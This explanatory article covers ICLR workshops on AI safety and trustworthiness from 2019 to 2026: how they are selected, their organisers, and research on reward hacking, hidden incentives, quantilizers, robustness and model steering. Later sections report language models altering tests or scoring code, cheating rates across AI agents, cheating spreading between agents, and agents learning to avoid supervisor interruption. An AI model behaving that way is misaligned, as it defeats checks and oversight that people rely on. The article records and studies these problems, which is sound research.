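# ICLR workshops on safety, trustworthiness and responsible AI

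## What an ICLR workshop is and how safety workshops are chosen

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is an annual machine learning conference and, with NeurIPS and ICML, one of the three largest in the field. Its name refers to how a neural network turns raw data, such as pixels or words, into internal features it can use for a task, but the conference covers almost every kind of deep-learning work. It sets aside a day or two for workshops before or after the main programme. Each workshop is a meeting on one topic, proposed and run by volunteers. Since 2019 some of these workshops have dealt with the safety, trustworthiness or responsible use of AI. Their organisers have understood safety in different ways. Some asked whether a system pursues the purpose its designers intended, and others whether a model has measurable properties such as robustness and privacy.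 More recent organisers have looked at how AI systems interact with people and act in the world.

Workshops organised by topic began in 2019, when ICLR invited proposals for "informal gatherings of people of similar interests" and left the format almost entirely open. Ten took place that year, according to ICLR's call for 2020, including Safe Machine Learning. The topics ICLR suggested to organisers in 2019 and 2020 included fairness, transparency and governance, but not safety. The 2027 list includes safety in a single entry with fairness, privacy and interpretability.

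A few terms recur in the titles and papers of these workshops. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text, are the best-known kind. ICLR held a 2023 workshop on understanding foundation models, which its organisers called "poorly understood". Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual formal definition, a classifier f correctly labels an input x as y, and an attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, for which f(x + δ) ≠ y. If no such change exists, the classifier is robust at x for changes up to size ε.

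### Workshop papers and conference papers

A main conference paper is supposed to be finished work, and it goes through months of review before entering the conference's permanent record. A workshop paper can be much less finished. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, the four workshop chairs (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues) encouraged every workshop to open a track for "tiny or short" papers. Their examples include a simple idea with a first test, a modest theoretical result, and a re-analysis of someone else's published paper. They barred AI-generated papers from this track but allowed authors to use AI as an aid.

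The 2026 workshop *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* took short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to nine, while a workshop on responsible machine learning set a single limit of four pages in its *Call for Papers*. Both used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. The review is quick. For 2026 the chairs suggested 30 January as the deadline for papers and required every workshop to announce its decisions by 1 March, which left about a month to find reviewers, read the papers and decide. Acceptance at an ICLR workshop therefore means that a few researchers in the area read the paper fairly quickly and thought it worth discussing.

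Most of these papers are also non-archival, meaning the workshop does not formally publish them, so authors remain free to submit the same work to a conference or journal. The organisers of *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* announced this status in their call, and those of the responsible machine learning workshop let authors choose whether their paper would appear on the workshop's website. ICLR does not require workshops to be non-archival, and Araujo and colleagues only asked each workshop to make its status public. The remote sensing workshop, for example, offered some authors a place in journal proceedings, according to ICLR's 2026 programme.

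Anyone can still read and cite non-archival papers, because organisers must post every accepted paper on OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for submissions and reviews. The posted version may not be the last one, so a reader who wants to rely on a result should look for a later paper by the same authors.

### From proposal to decision

The chairs choose workshops before any of the papers exist. For the April 2026 conference, applications opened on 8 September 2025 and closed on 10 October. Each team had to submit a summary, a tentative schedule, biographies of the organisers, an estimate of the audience and a plan for attracting it. It also had to describe how people who could not travel would access the material, and name speakers who had expressed tentative interest. The chairs also wanted an explicit list of the problems on which the organisers hoped to see progress, and why they matter.

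*Workshops at ICLR 2025*, by Sui, Alquier and colleagues, describes the review procedure that they introduced as chairs that year and that their successors kept. Each proposal gets at least three reviews, which its authors can see. Reviewers first check the hard requirements, such as handling conflicts of interest and leaving enough room in the programme for contributed papers. Only the high-ranking proposals are then compared on softer criteria.

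The guidance for 2026 lists ten criteria. They cover the importance of the topic, whether the workshop is likely to break new ground, the time left for discussion, the quality of the speakers, the experience and diversity of the team, and opportunities for newcomers and people with little funding. The last criterion, "points of difference", is how the workshop differs from earlier ones at ICLR. The chairs do not use a pass mark. They check the reviews for errors and unfairness, then choose the workshops "via consensus and judgment", considering the programme as a whole to avoid repeating topics and speakers.

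Under the conflict-of-interest rules, chairs may not organise a workshop or give an invited talk at one. Chairs and reviewers may not influence a decision about a proposal if one of its organisers is from their own institution, and a large company counts as a single institution worldwide. This matters for safety workshops because the big AI developers employ many of the people who might organise, review or speak. Organisers may not give talks at their own workshop beyond a short introduction.

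How many proposals succeed depends mostly on how much space the venue has. Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues report in *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* that ICLR accepted 26 of 51 proposals (51%), including five fully virtual workshops that needed no room. In 2024, the number of proposals doubled to 103, and the conference in Vienna had one day of workshops. It could accept only 20 (19.4%), according to *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024* by Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues. In 2025, the chairs had two days in Singapore and accepted 40 of 122 (32.8%). For 2026, in Rio de Janeiro, ICLR accepted 40 of 135 valid proposals (29.6%).

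The 2026 acceptance rate is slightly overstated because it does not count all 151 proposals submitted. The rate falls to 26.5% when measured against all submissions, as the 2025 rate was. The programme held twenty workshops a day in each of the last three years, so the odds improved after 2024 because a second day was added, not because the standard was lowered. NeurIPS, the larger sister conference, is somewhat harder to get into. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22.5%, for its December 2026 meetings in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. These rates cover proposals on all topics.

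### Rules that shape the safety workshops

The credit for "points of difference", which was not among the seven criteria of 2020, gives organisers a reason to present each workshop as new. By 2026 this habit is easy to see in the abstracts. The team behind *Agents in the Wild*, a workshop on AI systems that take actions over many steps, called it "the first dedicated venue" for the safety of such systems in real use. The *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* team listed recent workshops at other conferences and explained how theirs differed. The rule can't be the whole cause, though, because researchers advertise novelty in most things they write. In 2021 the organisers of a workshop on security and safety already described their event on the ICLR site as one of the "first attempts" to bring two communities together.

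When several strong proposals cover the same topic, the chairs accept one. They may then ask the losing teams whether to pass their proposals on to the winners, who can choose to offer a merger. In 2020 the chairs could suggest a merger themselves during the review. Several teams may therefore have proposed a topic that appears only once in a year's programme, so the programme alone is a poor measure of interest.

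The chairs decide when two workshops are too similar, and in 2026 they applied the rule narrowly. Agents in the Wild, held on 26 April, covered safety and security. Agentic AI in the Wild, held the next day, covered hallucination, the tendency of models to produce false or baseless statements. A third workshop that year covered fairness in agents, among other topics.

ICLR neither favours nor penalises an existing workshop series, but the team must include people who have not organised it before. Some series still do well, such as the remote-sensing workshop, which reached its fourth edition in 2026. The general safety workshops have not formed a similar series. No title in the table below appears twice, so each new team has to define safety for itself.

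The chairs also cap organisers at eight per workshop and let nobody organise, or speak in, more than two proposals. The 2022 workshop *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* had twelve organisers, which would break today's rule. The chairs have not always enforced the cap. The 2026 programme lists ten names under a workshop on agents that keep learning for as long as they are in use.

For 2027, ICLR now counts every role, including advisers and student volunteers, toward the limit of eight organisers. The limit of two proposals per speaker now expressly covers panellists, and teams must supply an OpenReview identifier for each person they invite so that the chairs can spot overlaps. NeurIPS introduced the same two limits in 2026.

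Organizers must also now nominate at least one experienced researcher from outside their team to help review proposals, because reviewers are in short supply. In 2025, 96 reviewers wrote 512 reviews, about 4.2 for each proposal. In 2026 there were more proposals but only 74 reviewers, who wrote 417 reviews, about 3.1 for each valid proposal and barely above the minimum. The conference will also supply tools that flag AI-generated papers and reviews. If a workshop accepts AI systems as main authors or reviewers, its organizers must explain in the proposal what role those systems will play.

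The 2027 workshops will take place in San Francisco on 29 and 30 April 2027. The call gives the year as 2026, but this is clearly an error because its deadline for accepted papers is in February 2027. The chairs were due to notify applicants on 29 November 2026, but no list of accepted workshops was public in early December.

### The safety workshops, 2019 to 2026

The table includes an ICLR workshop if its title presents safety, security, trust, reliability, responsibility, fairness or the alignment of AI with people as the main subject, and if it covers AI in general rather than one field of application. These criteria exclude workshops on finance and health care that have "responsible" or "trustworthy" in their names. They also exclude some workshops on related subjects, such as AI for Peace, a 2026 workshop on military uses of machine learning, and Human-AI Coevolution, from 2025. The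 recurring workshop Representational Alignment has a different subject, the comparison of internal representations in artificial and biological neural systems.

Two of the early titles are often shortened. The 2020 workshop's full title was *Towards Trustworthy ML: Rethinking Security and Privacy for ML*. Its organisers planned it for Addis Ababa but moved it online. The 2022 workshop was titled *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, and a related NeurIPS workshop later that year added the word "trustworthy". Where the date column gives two days, the workshop took place on one of them.

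| Date | Title | City |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2019 | Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance | New Orleans |
| 26 April 2020 | Towards Trustworthy ML: Rethinking Security and Privacy for ML | Online (planned for Addis Ababa) |
| May 2021 | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | Online |
| May 2021 | Responsible AI | Online |
| May 2021 | Robust and Reliable Machine Learning in the Real World | Online |
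| 29 April 2022 | Socially Responsible Machine Learning | Online |
| 4 or 5 May 2023 | Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models | Kigali |
| 4 or 5 May 2023 | Pitfalls of Limited Data and Computation for Trustworthy ML | Kigali |
| 11 May 2024 | Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models | Vienna |
| 11 May 2024 | Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models | Vienna |
| 27 or 28 April 2025 | Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications | Singapore |
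| 27 or 28 April 2025 | Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | Singapore |
| 27 or 28 April 2025 | Quantify Uncertainty and Hallucination in Foundation Models: The Next Frontier in Reliable AI | Singapore |
| 26 April 2026 | Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond | Rio de Janeiro |
| 26 April 2026 | Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems | Rio de Janeiro |
| 27 April 2026 | Principled Design for Trustworthy AI: Interpretability, Robustness, and Safety Across Modalities | Rio de Janeiro |
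| 27 April 2026 | Agentic AI in the Wild: From Hallucinations to Reliable Autonomy | Rio de Janeiro |

Other organisations hold meetings in the same city in the same week, and people can easily mistake these for part of the conference. The best-known is the *Singapore Alignment Workshop*, which the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI held on 23 April 2025, with some talks dated the day before. FAR.AI advertised it as "held around ICLR 2025". It had its own programme committee and sponsors, and it belonged to a separate series that met most recently in Seoul in July 2026. ICLR's chairs did not select it, so the rules above did not apply to it.

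The people overlap more than the institutions do. Zico Kolter, one of the twelve organisers of the 2022 ICLR workshop, gave a talk at the Singapore meeting, and Diyi Yang, an invited speaker at the 2022 workshop, was on the Singapore meeting's programme committee. Several Singapore talks, on reward hacking (scoring well on a stated objective in a way the designers did not intend) and on deceptive models, would have fit well in the 2019 ICLR workshop.

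## Safety as doing what was intended: the 2019 workshop

*Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance* took place in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. ICLR's *SafeML2019* lists eight organisers. Silvia Chiappa, Ray Jiang, Victoria Krakovna and Jonathan Uesato worked at DeepMind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Adrian Weller were at Cambridge, Andrew Trask was at Oxford and Christina Heinze-Deml was at ETH Zürich.

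Krakovna (2019) wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the organisers' main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Near-term work deals with faults in systems already in use, such as a lending model that discriminates. Long-term work deals with much more capable future systems, and mostly with whether their goals would match people's. The organisers connected the two in the abstract of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, warning that many current faults could get worse with progress, because a better system is also better at finding clever ways to satisfy a badly chosen objective. They drew their reviewers from both groups. The list on the workshop's site includes Solon Barocas, who studies fairness, and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who worked on aligning future systems.

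### Specification, robustness and assurance

The organisers credited their three areas to Pedro Ortega and colleagues, who had set them out in 2018. An earlier DeepMind project, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Ortega and colleagues, 2017), had only two. It used small test worlds in which an agent sees its reward but not a separate score that the researchers use to measure its performance. A world poses a specification problem if the reward and the score differ, and a robustness problem if they match but the agent can still fail.

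In the 2019 scheme, specification means defining the purpose of the system, and reward hacking falls under it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The designers of one such program rewarded it for scoring points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, though they wanted it to race. It drove in a small circle to hit the same boost over and over and never finished the race.

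Robustness means designing a system to withstand disturbance. At the workshop, Avraham Ruderman presented a method of searching for the situations in which an agent performs worst. It exposed basic failures, such as not finding the goal in a simple maze.

Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling a system before and during its operation. One problem in assurance is interruptibility. If a supervisor's interruptions lower an agent's reward, the agent may learn to avoid them.

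The best argument for the scheme is that it covers both today's unfair systems and the behaviour of future ones. The organisers listed fairness under specification, next to reward hacking. A lending model trained on past decisions can reproduce past prejudice without any malfunction or attacker, because its objective rewards matching those decisions. A far more capable system that pursued a badly written goal would also have a specification problem. Outside ICLR, CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, grouped the problems of AI safety under the same three headings.

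The headings overlap somewhat. The organisers listed adaptation to changing data under robustness, but they used specification as the heading for a talk about agents that change their own data.

### The talks and panels

Each area had one invited talk and one talk chosen from the submitted papers. For specification, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley spoke about stating the value alignment problem mathematically. He used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from people's behavior what reward they are pursuing.

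Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain gave the robustness talk. Goodfellow urged researchers to consider attacks other than small changes to an input, and to build defences that change over time. On assurance, Cynthia Rudin argued that a model people can understand need not be less accurate, especially in practical applications. Beomsu Kim followed with an explanation of why training a network on adversarial examples makes its gradients easier to interpret. (A gradient shows how the output responds to small changes in the input.)

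One panel discussed where the research areas overlap and mainly concluded that progress in interpretability would help with every safety problem. The other panel discussed priorities and recommended more realistic attacks in adversarial research, better cybersecurity and more help from social scientists in defining fairness. It also wanted richer test environments for value alignment, such as tasks in the game Minecraft that require building new structures without touching existing ones.

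### How far the two groups met

About 100 people attended. Of the 35 accepted papers, Krakovna counted only 5 on long-term safety and 14 on adversarial examples. The other 16 included 5 on interpretability, 2 on fairness and 1 on privacy. About half of the near-term submissions had been on adversarial examples, so the imbalance came mostly from what researchers submitted. The workshop gave researchers working on long-term safety a place on the programme, but most of the papers would have suited a workshop on robustness.

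Two later studies measured how far researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They divide the research slightly differently, because both count adversarial robustness as safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, including ICLR, between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They also described the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one to the other. That figure is less striking given that it was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. By their own classification, however, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The data exclude non-archival workshops, where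 some of the mixing may happen.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,555 papers on how seriously each engaged with the other field, and checked a sample themselves. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, and only 59 papers brought the concerns of both fields together. A technical paper on one narrow problem often has no reason to discuss a neighbouring field, so the 95.4% is not as bad as it sounds.

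None of those 59 papers dealt with robustness to attack, the workshop's most common subject, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. The fields overlapped most often on value alignment, where researchers apply a safety method, such as learning a reward from human feedback, to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. In 2019, value alignment and other long-term subjects made up only a seventh of the accepted papers.

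### An agent that changes its own task

David Krueger presented one of the five long-term papers, written with Tegan Maharaj, Shane Legg and Jan Leike. It concerns systems whose output affects the data they receive later. Krakovna's example is a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. In the version that a Cambridge reading group circulated on Talks.cam (2019), the robot has learned that its owner drinks coffee in the morning. When the owner tries to sleep in, the robot wakes them up. Nobody asked it to change the task in this way, but doing so improves its score by making the prediction easier to get right.

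Designers can hide this incentive by making a learner myopic, so that it counts only the reward of the current step. Changing the owner's habits increases later rewards, so a myopic learner should ignore it. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, argued that the incentive can return with meta-learning, which adds an outer procedure that adjusts how the learning works. In the paper's version, many learners train in parallel, and the outer procedure regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Learners that happened to improve their own circumstances earlier now have better results, so the outer procedure copies them, even though no learner counted future rewards.

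Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave a fuller account of the test. At each step an agent either defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on this choice and on its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore settles at −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. A myopic learner should defect, so cooperating counts as failing this test, because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its later situation. The basic learners passed, but large populations under the outer procedure often failed.

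Failures also occurred without meta-learning. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last choice, so cooperation tended to coincide with the good results of earlier cooperation.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that improves its surroundings leaves the benefit to the next occupant, so it gains no advantage in selection. In most settings this reduced cooperation to about the level of the basic learners, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some small populations.

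### Quantilizers and the limits of optimisation

Ryan Carey of Oxford tested a way to limit reward hacking without first finding the mistake in the objective. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation focused on advanced AI, had proposed the method in 2015. The abstract of Taylor's paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

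A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which records how often people take each action when they demonstrate the task. It ranks those actions by the stated objective, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses at random among them in their original proportions. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of what people do. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it comes close to choosing the best-scoring action anyone demonstrated.

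Now suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), never below zero, that the stated objective leaves out. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution, and scaling it up so that the probabilities again add to one, makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

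Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the people it learned from.

Suppose that one in every thousand strategies traders use would set off a crash costing $500 million, and the rest have no hidden cost. The traders' expected cost is then $0.5 million per choice. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes a crash at most one time in a hundred, so its expected cost is at most $5 million. With q = 0.01 the limit rises to $50 million. A system that maximises profit would cause a crash every time, at a cost of $500 million, if the crash strategy were the most profitable. A smaller q allows a higher score on the stated objective but weakens the guarantee, which also depends on how safely the traders themselves behave.

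The guarantee also depends on the objective leaving out only harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the guarantee disappears when the objective can leave out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms. These may cancel out across everything people do, but the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. In that case, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

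Carey then changed the rewards in three standard test environments so that they encouraged gaming. Quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing. Carey compared them with plain imitation and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the stated reward.

| Environment | Stated reward | Intended result | What the reward maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
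| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the reward maximiser in all three environments but clearly beat imitation in only one. Krakovna writes that they beat both everywhere, and the claim in the paper's abstract is almost as strong, but the detailed results don't support this. Pinball was the only environment where the guarantee applied, and imitation did slightly better there. This is probably because the guarantee covers an ideal quantilizer, while Carey's networks could only approximate one from a limited number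 of recordings.

### Do solutions for present systems carry over?

The panel on overlaps warned that near-term and long-term problems may look alike, but a fix for a current system might not be general enough to help with value alignment.

The panel suggested that work on adversarial examples could help with alignment, because a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function. If so, making classifiers more robust could teach researchers how to make rewards harder to game. Researchers also have little choice but to study existing systems, since they can't run experiments on future ones.

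Later work on two of the workshop's papers gives the warning some support. Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping in a simulated news recommender. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article used the service less. With meta-learning, the recommender became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more. Context swapping had worked in the simple tests but was not effective here.

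The other case involves physical danger in games. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents in simple grid worlds and found that they did not reliably avoid catastrophes in new ones, even after training on 1,000 worlds. Combining the outputs of several networks reduced the catastrophes. Their Oxford group, OATML (2019), then tried the same idea in CoinRun, a running and jumping game, and found no significant reduction. A jump in CoinRun can last about five steps, and the researchers suspected that averaging the networks made the agent's choices inconsistent from one step to the next. The networks' uncertainty still helped predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead.

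Both failures came when researchers moved from a toy problem to a slightly harder one. That is a bad sign for methods that have to work on far more capable systems, although two examples are too few to show whether such methods generally fail on harder problems.

Researchers continued to study reward hacking after the workshop. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe, Krueger and colleagues, later gave a formal definition, under which a stated reward is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. By 2025 the problem had appeared in language models that write software. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code to get higher scores.

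The rate of cheating now varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. In December 2026 it was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA (2026) reported 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. There is some support for the organisers' worry that better systems would find more ways to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment with impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. But GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available and had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, so greater capability does not have to bring more cheating. Training seems to matter a good deal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found rates from 0% to 13.9%, with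 large differences between styles of training.

Cheating can spread among agents working in groups, a difficulty that the 2019 papers did not cover. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

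## Trustworthiness as a set of model properties: workshops since 2021

Most of the general safety workshops since 2021 have started from the model and divided trustworthiness into properties such as robustness, privacy, fairness, truthfulness and interpretability, whereas the 2019 organisers started from the purpose of a system. For each property, researchers agree on a definition, look for ways to make a model violate it, measure how often they succeed, and try to reduce that rate.

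The best argument for this approach is that other people can check the results. For example, a classifier's robust accuracy at size ε is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every change up to that size. Nobody can try every change, but researchers can find upper and lower bounds. If an attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 images and a verification program proves that 45 others are safe, its robust accuracy on those 100 images is between 45% and 60%. Any group with a better attack or proof can settle some of the remaining 15.

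The approach also lets many groups contribute, because they can improve on a published result without a theory of what AI should be for. The programme of the 2019 workshop lists 35 papers, and those of three later workshops list 50 in 2021, 99 in 2025 and 144 in 2026.

### Security and safety in 2021

Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein and Dawn Song organised the ICLR workshop *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, held online on 7 May 2021. In the abstract, they associated security with worst-case attacks and safety with constraints a system must respect, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians. The nine invited speakers included David Wagner, Aleksander Madry and Raquel Urtasun. Judging by their titles, only about four of the 50 papers were on safety in the organisers' sense, including two on safe reinforcement learning. Most of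 the rest were on attacks and defences.

One of the two contributed talks presented RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers. Its creators run the same strong set of attacks on every model, so developers can't make a defence look good by testing it against a weak attack. A poster on "imbalanced gradients" described one way an attack can be weak. Many attacks follow the gradient of a score made of two parts. If one part dominates, the attack goes in a poor direction and fails, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

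The other talk, on a method called Ditto, was about how fairness and robustness to attacks can conflict in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. A fair system should work about equally well for every device, so designers may give more weight to devices with poor results. But a malicious device can fake poor results to gain influence. If designers discard unusual devices to keep attackers out, they may also discard honest users with unusual data.

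Ditto gives each device k its own model v, chosen to minimise

F_k(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖²,

where F_k(v) is the model's error on that device's data and w is the shared model. With λ = 0 the device learns alone, and with a very large λ it simply uses the shared model. Values in between let an unusual user keep a suitable model and limit the damage from a corrupted shared one. The conflict is weaker as a result, although someone still has to choose λ.

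### The 2023 workshop and its claim to be first

Yu Cheng, Boxin Wang, Bo Li, Tom Goldstein, Sanmi Koyejo and Yejin Choi organised *Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models*, held in Kigali on 4 May 2023. They were concerned that models trained on very large amounts of data can produce toxic text, reinforce prejudice and leak personal information. In their call for papers, they asked for work on verifiable guarantees of robustness, fairness and privacy, on "unlearning" methods that remove harmful or private material from a trained model, and on "futuristic concerns". They offered $1,000 for the best paper and $500 for an honourable mention.

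The invited speakers were Tatsunori Hashimoto, Yulia Tsvetkov, Ben Zhao, Roger Grosse, He He and Diyi Yang. Four of them joined Himabindu Lakkaraju for ICLR's *Panel Discussion*.

The organisers of the 2023 workshop called it the "first attempt" to connect research on large-scale AI models with work on ethics, fairness, privacy and security (ICLR, 2023). Of these five topics, only large-scale models were new. Five months earlier, in December 2022, NeurIPS's *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* was announced as a "first attempt" to connect security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning. The 2021 team had also used nearly the same words about security and safety. Bo Li helped organise all three workshops, so the 2023 team must have known about the earlier ones.

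The 2022 team had made a more careful case on its own site, acknowledging that other workshops covered attacks on machine learning but arguing that none had social responsibility as its central theme (TSRML, 2022). Its diversity statement mentioned organisers who were new to "this workshop series", although that year's workshop was the first. Workshops on security alone go back further. ICLR's *Related Workshops*, a list compiled for a 2023 workshop on hidden backdoors in models, includes one held at NeurIPS in 2017.

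The abstract for ICLR's *Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models* omits the word "first" and says only that the workshop is to bridge the gap. That wording is accurate, but ICLR gives credit for "points of difference", which favours the bolder wording with "first".

### Two workshops on 11 May 2024

Two workshops on overlapping subjects met on the same day in Vienna. On the site for *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, the organisers listed eleven topics, mostly threats and defences, including privacy leaks, copyright, toxic speech, false statements and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave (ICLR, 2024). The invited speakers included Bo Li, Hashimoto and Graham Neubig.

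ICLR's *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists the organisers as Yisen Wang, Ting Wang, Jinghui Chen, Chaowei Xiao, Jieyu Zhao, Nanyun Peng, Yulia Tsvetkov and Anima Anandkumar. Xiao was also listed as an invited speaker, which ICLR's current rules would not allow.

The other workshop, ICLR's *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2024), also had a list of problems, but its organisers asked too whether the causes of unreliable behaviour lay in a model's training data, objective, architecture or learned weights. They also asked whether theory could guarantee reliability, and how to predict the consequences if people misused a very capable model. The call invited discussion of how to align models that have "potentially superhuman capabilities" with human values, a subject closer to the 2019 workshop's long-term papers.

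Huaxiu Yao, Mohit Bansal, Zhun Deng, Pavel Izmailov, Chelsea Finn, He He, Pang Wei Koh, Eric Mitchell and Cihang Xie organised the workshop. Speakers included Lilian Weng, Been Kim and Nicolas Papernot. Alexandra Souly (2024) presented the work of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in a 15-minute slot.

### Testing a test: language models and surveys

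One contributed talk examined a method for measuring whose views a language model represents. Researchers had been giving models opinion surveys and comparing their answers with those of different groups of people. Some hoped to replace human respondents altogether, which would be much cheaper. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested the method on the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau questionnaire whose real answers are known.

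The version published at NeurIPS 2024 covered 43 models. The researchers presented each question as multiple choice and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter. They found that the letters and their order strongly affected the results, and that models tended to favour the option labelled A. When they corrected for this by shuffling the options and averaging the results, the answers came close to random guessing, whatever the model's size or training data.

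For example, suppose a question has four options and a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, regardless of what the options say. If each answer appears equally often under each letter, its average probability is (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.25. The model will then seem to resemble any group of people whose answers are evenly spread. It will look much closer to a group that splits 30/25/25/20 than to one that splits 90/5/3/2, even though its answers don't depend on the content of the options.

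In the study's data, the groups that models seemed to represent best were those whose answers were most evenly spread across the options. This undermines claims about a model's opinions that rest only on how closely its answers match a group's. The study tested multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't rule out consistent leanings when models write freely.

Later work suggests that the choice of model matters more than the format of the question. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), models with at least 32 billion parameters matched people's answers better than models with one or three billion in all four sets of results. Labelling the answer options, instead of giving only their text, worsened the match in all four, but made much less difference than model size.

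### Steering a model without retraining it

The talk on Value Augmented Sampling presented a way to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The usual method, reinforcement learning, adjusts the weights, and training can be unstable because the model and the estimate of its future reward change together. Another method, best-of-N, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It works well but takes a lot of computation to run.

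Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, keep the original model frozen and train a separate estimator on its answers. While the model is writing, the estimator predicts the final reward for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). If s is the text so far, a is a possible next word, π₀(a|s) is the frozen model's probability for that word and V(s,a) is the predicted reward, the new probability is

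π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(V(s,a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This choice maximises the expected value of V minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The number β therefore sets the price of departing from the original model.

Suppose the frozen model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the estimator predicts rewards of 1 and 2 respectively. The second word's probability rises to about 0.42 with β = 10, 0.64 with β = 1, and 0.99 with β = 0.2.

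Han and colleagues report that the method beat two common training methods, PPO and DPO, on standard benchmarks. It roughly equalled best-of-128 while taking less compute to run. They also point out that it can adapt models such as ChatGPT whose weights are not public, though the formula requires the provider to reveal word probabilities.

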